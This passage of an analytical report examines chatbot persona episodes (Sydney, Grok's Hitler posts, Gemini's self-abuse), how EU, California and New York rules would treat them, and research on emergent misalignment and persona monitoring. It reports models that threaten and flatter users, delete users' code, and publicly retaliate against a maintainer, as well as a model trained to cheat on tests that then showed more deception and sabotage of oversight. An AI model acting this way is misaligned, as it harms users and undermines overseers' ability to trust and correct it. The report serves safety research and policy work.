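The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not come out until 26 September. Consultation on it ran until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but by early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not published it.

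### The duty that does cover chatbot makers

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It began in August 2025, a few weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler and in the last days of the Gemini episode. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

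Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, but the draft guidance explicitly excludes Article 55, so a developer can't simply borrow the guidance's "large scale" test for rights infringements. The developer has only the text of point (c), which, read literally, could make quite a small infringement reportable.

Companies can voluntarily sign the general-purpose AI code of practice to show how they will comply with the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code has a lower tier that the Act lacks. Signatories report only serious incidents, but they also use near misses to identify risks. A serious incident or a near miss can require them to update their report on a model, or to reassess their whole safety framework if the event suggests the risks are no longer acceptable. The code also suggests watching public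 forums and social media for patterns of use, which is where both Gupta's complaint and the Gemini screenshots appeared.

Of all the tiers in these texts, this one fits persona episodes best, but imperfectly. The code focuses on four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A chatbot that urges one columnist to leave his wife is manipulative, but not on a large scale. Also, if a company only tracks a near miss, the record stays inside the company.

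Some companies report more than they have to. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents filled a dormant German wiki with their own messages. Hennis doubts that the episode met the definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious breach of fundamental rights. The code may have made filing easier, because it states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

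A regulator can also ask about incidents without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. But the incidents that prompted these questions had already made headlines. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that one of them, the break-in by OpenAI's models at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

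### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote its four triggers, three of which need somebody or something to have come to harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
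- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining trigger requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Gomez and colleagues put the threshold for "catastrophic" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

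The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whereas the final version can apply before anyone is hurt.

Gomez and colleagues object that California's thresholds miss moderately severe events, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. They prefer DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which has several lower thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states, or a loss above €100,000. Reach and duration would be better measures of persona episodes than casualties, and a developer can track both. For instance, xAI knew that its faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours.

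### The three episodes against the triggers

None of these duties applied to Sydney or to Grok's July posts when they happened, so the table treats all three episodes as if they took place now and the models were large enough to be covered.

| Trigger | Sydney | Grok | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| EU: infringement of rights obligations | Unlikely | Arguable | No |
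| EU: serious harm to property | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Code of practice: near miss to track | Arguable | Arguable | Unlikely |
| California and New York: triggers that require harm | No | No | No |
| California and New York: deceiving the developer | No | No | No |

The Grok episode is the only plausible serious incident. Grok's posts were public hate speech, and several EU countries ban at least some of that, but it is hard to identify which obligation xAI infringed. Gomez and colleagues note that point (c) can't work as a trigger until somebody has listed all the relevant obligations, decided what infringes each, and translated this into signs that a developer can observe. xAI had no such list in July 2025, although it could see that the posts were vile.

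Sydney's false murder accusation is its strongest candidate under the same heading. If the chatbot had accused a European, a lawyer could argue that the accusation breached EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. One person isn't "a large scale", but that may not settle the question, because the draft guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Under the draft guidance, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer be used for its intended purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The code Gemini deleted meets the first condition because a deleted file can't be used. The second condition is a percentage with no minimum in euros, so destroying something very cheap could count as serious damage. According to a footnote, however, assessors should also consider scale, scope and monetary value.

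All three episodes clearly fail California's deception trigger because none of the chatbots hid anything from its developer. Sydney directed its hostility at users and described its supposed wishes to a newspaper columnist. Grok posted on a public network, and Gemini told its users at length that it had failed. Persona episodes are usually conspicuous, which is why people hear about them. A chatbot that adopted a hostile character and concealed it from monitoring could meet the trigger, but only if someone also showed that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

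### Three remedies and the data they need

Gomez and colleagues recommend changing the filters' criteria, partly through a grouping rule like the one DORA already applies to IT failures with the same root cause. Their version covers technical, capability and contextual causes, each with its own time window. This is feasible within one company, where xAI, for example, could have connected its "white genocide" episode of May 2025 with the posts of July, since it blamed changes to Grok's instructions for both. Across companies, somebody would have to collect information about causes from competitors, and Gomez and colleagues suggest sharing it in anonymised form. Even then, the time window could exclude related episodes. Microsoft and xAI both partly blamed a chatbot that matched the user's tone, but their episodes were more than two years apart, and few sensible windows would be that long.

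Gomez and colleagues propose accounting for vulnerable users by adjusting severity according to who was affected. A message that a columnist can shrug off may be dangerous to someone with psychosis. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but this information isn't used in incident scores. A tracker that relies on news reports would seldom have it, and publishing it would raise privacy concerns. Gomez and colleagues don't specify how large the adjustment should be. Raising the score by one level would take Copilot's reply to the user who claimed to have PTSD from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 3 for a stricter rater, still below a cut-off of 4.

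The most ambitious remedy, from Gomez and colleagues, is to respond to abnormal changes in harms that never stop, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. If some chatbot is always upsetting a user, a filter triggered by the presence of harm will either stay on permanently or never switch on.

A hypothetical company handles 10 million conversations a day, and its software normally flags two threats to users per million, or 20 a day. Chance alone would typically move the daily count by four or five. If the count jumps to 60 after an update, something has almost certainly changed, even if all 60 threats would score a 2. A public tracker couldn't detect this change. If it normally records three persona episodes a year, it would record six or more by chance about one year in twelve.

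Developers have to supply the data continuously and in comparable form, and at present they don't. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is the share of users with certain risk factors. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. The two companies measured different things, and both published one-off studies. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on definitions first, then setting up continuous monitoring, and only then choosing the tolerances.

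Relying on change makes a chatbot that threatens people at a steady rate look normal. A developer that sets its own baseline could also start from a bad one. Gomez and colleagues partly address this by allowing fixed thresholds for particular harms as well as thresholds based on sudden rises.

They also argue that reporting should be mandatory, because developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to share them. But developers don't see everything. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A system that counted only what the monitors flagged would miss many user complaints.

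### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission defends its narrow definition on the grounds that a broader one could bring authorities a flow of reports on incidents that don't require them to act. This argument is serious because the OECD monitor already holds nearly 18,000 entries from news coverage alone, and journalists write about far fewer bad chatbot conversations than occur. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where people have to check many automated alerts and more sensitive monitors produce more false alarms. Inspectors who review rude chatbot replies have less time to investigate more serious failures, such as a hospital system that misses cancers.

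The overload argument is weaker against keeping a record than against demanding an immediate response. The Commission gives early warning as the first aim of its reporting rules, but reports required only after death, serious illness or irreversible disruption come too late to prevent that harm and can only help prevent later cases. A two-tier system could avoid most of the overload by requiring urgent reports for serious harm and a periodic count of lesser episodes, grouped by cause, so that nobody has to read them one by one. The code of practice has something like the lower tier but doesn't require companies to send that information to anyone.

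Lower thresholds would still achieve little without people to act on the reports. Gupta's complaint about the early Bing chatbot was on Microsoft's own support forum, so no legal threshold kept it from reaching the company.

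## Whether persona episodes warn of more serious failures

The main reason to spend time recording and reporting low-scoring episodes is the belief that they warn of something worse. That belief combines three claims. The first is that whatever made a chatbot threaten a student could also make an AI system do serious damage. The second is that the threats come before the damage, so there is time to act. The third is that people who hear of an episode should raise their estimate of the chance that the same system, or its successor, will fail badly.

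A persona episode can share a cause with a more serious failure, come before one, or give reason to expect one, and any of these can be true without the others. A flaw could cause both embarrassing and dangerous behaviour, with the dangerous behaviour coming first. A company can have two failures in a row for unrelated reasons. An episode can also give reason to expect more serious failures without any common technical cause, if it reveals that the developer releases products without testing them properly.

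### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best evidence for a common cause comes from experiments that Jan Betley and colleagues started in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

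The result matters for persona episodes because one small change in training produced both hateful talk and hazardous advice. Betley's team didn't find the effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which suggests that the cause was what the answers implied about the character giving them, rather than the insecure code itself.

An OpenAI team looked for that character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect, then produced it again by training on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

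The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and boosted each one. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Boosting it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the damaged models made them behave better, which is evidence that the feature causes the bad behaviour as well as correlating with it.

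Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens a nasty character because that is an easy way to fit the new data, and the character's other habits come with it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) summarises a result from the same year that fits this account. A model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but this takes an extra training penalty because the broad version of the behaviour is more stable and efficient.

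### Whether the internal signal came early

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their ordinary tests detected misbehaviour once a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, or three-quarters of the code examples. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the tests still showed 0% misbehaviour.

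The signal appeared at a lower dose than the dose at which the tests caught a problem. But each mixture produced a separate model, and nobody watched a single model show the signal and later go wrong.

Another of their results comes closer to a warning of more serious failures. A model they had trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The main test alone would have missed this behavior.

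Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, it was easy to detect, and they compared a model before and after brief training. A developer who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job, but may still succeed. When the team ranked features using only the training data, without the questions that exposed the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100.

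All this supports monitoring a model's internals, which is different from treating a user's screenshot as a warning, because a screenshot doesn't show which features were active. The researchers also studied copies of GPT-4o that they had deliberately damaged, so their work can't establish that Sydney, Grok or Gemini had a toxic persona of this kind.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues give a better reason to take odd conversations seriously. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In one example, none of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

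They got larger numbers by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. In the standard test, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when it was told to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on a mixture with only 20% insecure code. Some misbehaviour appeared with 5% insecure code. This makes it more plausible that the signal Wang and colleagues saw at 5% was a true alarm, although their mixture contained good code instead of chat.

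The same experiments cast doubt on whether brief retraining can fix a model. Wang and colleagues had reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave their misaligned models up to 10,000 examples of good chat, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue.

Users of a popular chatbot try far more odd combinations of words than any test covers, so a user may well find a cue that the developer missed. For the same reason, passing a test after an episode is weak evidence that the model is sound. We can't estimate from this research how often real episodes come from hidden damage, because the researchers planted the damage themselves.

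### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a simpler way to track a model's character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their method. The method starts with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Software uses the description to get some responses from the model that show the trait and others that don't. It averages the model's internal activity over each set of responses and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, a direction inside the model along which the trait gets stronger or weaker.

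Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait during a conversation, or subtract it to suppress the trait. *Correct, Don't Delete* notes that Chen and colleagues also used such vectors to flag individual training examples. Flagging is probably the most practical form of prediction in this research, because a developer can remove or correct a bad example before anyone uses the model.

Follow-up work is encouraging but limited. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that persona directions helped to detect harmful behaviour across contexts, but tested only two fairly small models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of one model's traits applies to other models or remains accurate after further training. If further training makes the map inaccurate, a developer may have to rebuild the monitor after every update,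 which is when character problems tend to arise.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the chatbot's whole character. The team had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely this activity resembled the default assistant's. The team then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

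The team tested whether drift led to harm by assigning the model a role and asking something innocuous in the first turn, then making a harmful request in the second, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests each. The further a model was from the assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

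The measurement predicts the harm, since it comes first. The drift also appears to cause the harm, because preventing the models from drifting beyond their normal range cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on other tasks. But the prediction covers only the next turn, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a chatbot that behaves strangely now will do something worse months later.

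The findings of Lu and colleagues shed some light on Sydney. They found that how close a model stayed to its assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and that pressing a model to reflect on itself was one cause of drift. Kevin Roose pressed Sydney in this way when he asked about its shadow self, and his request for help with a rake briefly brought the helpful assistant back. Sydney's return to declarations of love fits the findings less well. Microsoft has never published measurements that would settle whether they explain Sydney's behavior.

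### Gemini's self-abuse in the laboratory

Of the three reference episodes, Gemini's has the most direct experimental follow-up. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Google's open model Gemma 27B had reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini Flash also spiralled into self-criticism, though it stayed coherent.

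Google blamed a looping bug, but that wouldn't produce such a gap between its models and other companies' models. Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw versions of Gemma and two rival models expressed similar amounts of distress, but post-training reduced it in the rivals and increased it in Gemma. Gemma was the only Google model in this comparison, so applying the result to Gemini is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

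The screenshots from summer 2025 therefore pointed to a lasting trait that outsiders could reproduce. Soligo and colleagues suggest that this trait might lead to more serious failures in a more capable model, which might abandon tasks or pursue other goals to escape distress, but they didn't test this. They also found the trait easy to remove, since training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. Their measurements suggest that internal distress also fell, but they warn that in more capable models, removing the expression of distress without its cause may not be enough.

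### Replications and doubts

By late 2026 several teams had reproduced emergent misalignment, but the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets. On their scale, 0 means training changed nothing and 1 is the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The low score may partly reflect a training method that left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. Either way, the same bad data can severely affect one model and leave another almost unchanged, so a flaw in one company's chatbot is weak evidence that its competitors' chatbots share it.

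They also compared the usual eight-question test with detailed measurements of eight kinds of bad behaviour. The test score accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content but only 28% of the variation in deception. Insults are easy to notice, but these results suggest that they are a poor general warning sign and may reveal little about whether a model also deceives people.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) question how much measured misalignment rates mean. They scored the same set of answers in several reasonable ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were scored as misaligned. Unusual training data may be enough to destabilize a model's character, even if none of it is malicious.

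Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it. Forty good examples seemed to repair the model almost at once, and it was then harder to damage again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and much of this apparent recovery disappeared once the team matched the lengths. The team also found that sudden internal shifts, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, didn't reliably coincide with bad behaviour. These shifts are a different measure from the toxic persona feature, so the result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, but it is a reason not to trust an internal warning sign after one success.

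However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer particular questions afterwards. Some of the weakness seems to be present and measurable before anyone exposes it.

A deployed chatbot can misbehave like this without any bad training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed eight examples of harmful financial advice before unrelated questions to a model. When the examples looked like the model's own earlier answers, 32.4% of the scored replies were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text looked like documents. Grok's outburst could therefore have come from the posts and instructions it was given, as xAI said, and have revealed only a weakness that many models share. An outsider reading Grok's posts couldn't tell whether this or a flaw left by training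 was the cause, and the two would justify different forecasts.

### Sydney and the agent that attacked a maintainer

People who publicly argue that persona episodes warn of more serious failures usually pair an early episode with a later, worse one. Such a pair is good evidence only if both episodes had the same cause.

Hostility like Sydney's seems to have appeared again in February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists six reports about it.

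This episode closely resembles Sydney's, but this time the software could act on its hostility. Connor Leahy had warned about a more capable system of the same kind, and his warning described what was coming fairly well.

The causes look different, though. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the personality file the agent's anonymous operator later released. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that shouldn't stand down if it was right. An agent that retaliates under those instructions is arguably in character, whereas Sydney had departed from the character Microsoft intended. The operator also said the agent switched between models from several providers, and nobody has established which one wrote the article.

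It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it did, 20% that the operator directed the attack and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 2026 attack would probably have been just as likely if Sydney had been pleasant. The two cases are connected by a theme and by the general tendency of language models to play whatever character the preceding text suggests. All such models have that tendency to some degree, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

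### ChatGPT's flattery and later psychological harm

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. This was a persona episode, though a friendly one, because OpenAI's own specification discourages such behaviour. The company began a full rollback on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

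The post listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks. OpenAI later disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and there were reports of hospitalisations and deaths.

A common cause is quite plausible here. The withdrawn update can't have caused harm that began after the rollback, but a milder form of the same training pressure could have. A company that wants people to like its chatbot always has a reason to reward agreeable answers, and a chatbot that endorses whatever it hears is dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality.

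The evidence on whether the update came before the harm is much weaker. The 0.07% figure includes everyone who showed warning signs, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse, and there is no comparable figure from before April 2025. Some users may have been harmed before the update, with their cases reported only later.

Before the episode, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the automated tests and user trials looked good. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had been hinting at something important. This is a good argument for listening to testers, but it's unclear how reliable such warnings are, because OpenAI didn't say how many earlier updates had also felt slightly off and turned out fine.

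### Grok after July 2025

Two later episodes followed Grok's Hitler posts, and the smaller one has the clearer causal link to them. Within days of the posts, people noticed that the new Grok 4 gave its surname as MechaHitler. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral meme about the earlier episode. Publicity from the first episode had directly caused the surname episode, but the surname episode was less serious, so this isn't a case of a small failure warning of a bigger one.

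A far worse episode followed the July posts. Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, Grok generated and publicly shared about 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent, including about 23,000 that probably showed minors, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

The image-editing failure had little to do with Grok's character. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that it followed a new feature for editing pictures, and that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards". The pictures came from Aurora, a separate image generator, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok was doing what users asked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal clothing,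 and that the share fell below 10% by mid-January, apparently because xAI had added safeguards on X. By contrast, xAI had blamed the July episode on faulty code "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by Wccftech.

The two cases had different technical causes, but in both xAI released a change to a huge audience without adequate checks. Someone who concluded in July 2025 that xAI's release process was weak would have been right to expect more trouble, though nothing in the posts suggested that it would involve images.

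If Grok's record contains a true precursor, it is probably the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, which had the same stated cause as the July posts and were arguably less serious.

### How far one episode should move a forecast

Even if persona episodes and more serious failures share a cause, an episode may justify only a small change in the forecast of serious failures. The size of that change depends on how often episodes occur in models that have nothing seriously wrong with them. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

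Suppose that 10% of chatbot models have a deep flaw that could lead to a serious failure. Suppose also that 40% of flawed models have a persona episode in their first year, compared with 8% of sound ones. In a group of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 40 of those have an episode. The other 900 are sound and 72 of those have one. That makes 112 models with an episode, of which 40 are flawed:

P(flawed, given an episode) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.08) ≈ 0.36

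One episode raises the probability of a deep flaw from 10% to about 36%. That increase is large enough that it would justify a thorough investigation, although the model is still more likely to be sound than flawed. A year without an episode lowers the probability only slightly, from 10% to about 7%.

The result changes quickly if episodes are more common in sound models, with everything else the same.

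| Sound models with an episode | Probability of a deep flaw after one episode |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 69% |
| 8% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 10% |

In the last row, episodes are equally common in both groups, so seeing one is no reason to change the forecast at all.

Real rates are unknown, but mild departures from character are clearly common. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) questioned 23 models in the middle of a long coding session and found that 17 had drifted noticeably from their usual assistant style. Typically, a model that normally denies having preferences would name Python as its favourite language. If such drift counted as an episode, about 74% of models would have one. Even if every flawed model were among them, an episode would raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to only about 14%.

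Threatening a user is surely rarer than having a favourite programming language, so it should be stronger evidence of a serious flaw. But a chatbot with millions of users can do even rare things many times. Suppose a sound model threatens someone once in a million conversations and a flawed one does so five times. After 10 million conversations, the sound model will have made about 10 threats and the flawed one about 50, and both will almost certainly have been in the news. Knowing that a model has threatened someone is then almost no help in judging whether it is flawed. Knowing how many threats it makes per million conversations would help a lot, but usually only the developer has that number.

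Repeated episodes add evidence only if they are independent. Twenty screenshots of the same looping bug are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. With the original numbers, a second independent episode would raise the probability from 36% to about 74%.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept all the experiments above and still doubt that persona episodes are useful warnings. One reason is that a warning vague enough to match any later failure will always seem, in hindsight, to have come true. Someone who knows about the image scandal of January 2026 can look back through Grok's history and find a sign of trouble, but in July 2025 the same person might have predicted election interference, a violent attack or nothing in particular.

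Press coverage makes the link between persona episodes and later failures look stronger than it is, because reporters look harder for a company's next failure after an embarrassing one. Coverage of AI agents can also be unreliable. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes errors in reporting on the attack on Shambaugh and notes that much of the supposed AI behaviour on the agent platform Moltbook was clearly human. Some of the later failures in a list of paired episodes and failures may therefore not be AI failures.

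Users also set out to cause many of the episodes. When Lu and colleagues used prompts designed to push their three models into harmful roles, between 65% and 89% of the answers were harmful. Almost any model will misbehave under that much pressure, so a provoked episode belongs near the bottom of the table above. Gemini's users mostly wanted working code, so its self-abusive messages are better evidence of a trait than Roose's transcript is.

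Claims that a persona episode was just a bug are weak evidence that it doesn't warn of more serious failures, because companies have an interest in calling every failure a bug. Google called Gemini's failure a bug, but the experiments on Gemma suggest a more lasting problem. In Grok's case, Engadget reported xAI's statement that the old code had made the chatbot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. If that fully explains the episode, removing the code fixed the problem, and the episode is evidence only that the same mistake could recur.

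The most damaging objection to treating persona episodes as warnings is that nobody has measured how often serious failures follow them. A list of episodes that came before serious failures can't provide that rate, however long it is. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbots have a persona episode, and five of those 20 later fail badly. Those five cases would look like ignored warnings. But if 20 of the other 80 chatbots also fail badly, the failure rate is 25% in both groups, and the episodes didn't predict failure.

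Testing whether persona episodes warn of more serious failures would require counting the false alarms too, such as DPD's swearing chatbot, which no more serious failure is known to have followed. The count would also need serious failures that no persona episode preceded, and chatbots that had neither problem. Nobody keeps a list of chatbots with neither problem, and the record of false alarms is incomplete, since the OECD monitor appears to have no entry for Gemini's insults against itself.

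## How other safety fields score events that did little harm

Nuclear plants and airlines have too few disasters for regulators to learn from disasters alone, so regulators in both fields also rate events that hurt nobody, based on what those events could have become. To do this, they need to know which safeguards failed and which were left, but they don't need to predict which small failures will come before a disaster.

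### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, from "anomaly" at 1 to "major accident" at 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events that don't matter for safety get a 0. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990.

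An assessor rates an event's effect on three things: people and the environment, radiation barriers inside the facility, and "defence in depth", which means having several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent an accident. The event gets the highest of the three ratings.

The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains why weakened safeguards count toward an event's rating. Most events are failures of equipment or procedures, and many of these have no consequences. If assessors looked only at consequences, they would rate every such failure 0, whether it was serious or trivial. The MIT scale has this problem with Roose's conversation, which gets a 1 in every category when rated by hand.

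The defence-in-depth rating depends mainly on how bad an accident could have been if every safeguard had failed, and on how much protection remained. The assessor can add one level if the event revealed inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture or a common cause (a single fault that can disable several safeguards at once).

On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), an event that only weakened safeguards can be rated no higher than 3, and it can reach 3 only if a total failure of those safeguards could cause an accident at Level 5 or above. A single death from radiation is rated 4, so an event that could have killed someone but didn't ranks below one that did. An AI incident tracker could adopt a similar cap.

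INES scores reflect more than harm, even for accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is rated 5, one level above a radiation death, although it released little radiation and had no confirmed victims. Few nuclear engineers would call the meltdown the milder event. Some people would object that a severity score should measure only harm, and the objection has some force, because a 3 on INES can mean either that people received a harmful dose or that nobody did but almost no safeguards were left. Two separate scores would avoid this ambiguity.

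An assessor who applied the INES approach to Grok's posts of July 2025 would start with the safeguards. The model's training against hate speech failed, no filter stopped the posts, and xAI's staff deleted them only after they were public. The assessor might then raise the rating by one level for poor procedures, because two months earlier xAI had blamed another episode on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

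The IAEA also recommends issuing a provisional rating quickly and explaining any later change. This would suit persona episodes, since xAI took four days to explain what had happened. However, the IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because events at Level 2 and above are so few that their number varies a lot from year to year. Ranking chatbots by a handful of episodes would be unreliable for the same reason.

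### The probability of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and calculates how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. It set up its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979, after a review committee urged it to analyse precursors and the Three Mile Island accident made the need more urgent.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) defines a precursor as an initiating event or degraded condition that could lead to severe core damage if other things also went wrong. A loss of outside electricity is an initiating event, while a broken backup generator that nobody has needed yet is a degraded condition.

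For an initiating event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given what happened. They use a computer model of the particular plant. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), they set the probability of the event that occurred to 1 and the probabilities of all other initiating events to 0. For a degraded condition, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

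ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

Here CDP is the plant's normal probability of core damage over the same period. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives three thresholds, which apply to whichever figure the analysts calculated.

| Classification | Minimum CCDP or ΔCDP |
| --- | --- |
| Precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| Important precursor | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| Significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

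For initiating events, the lowest threshold can be higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns out.

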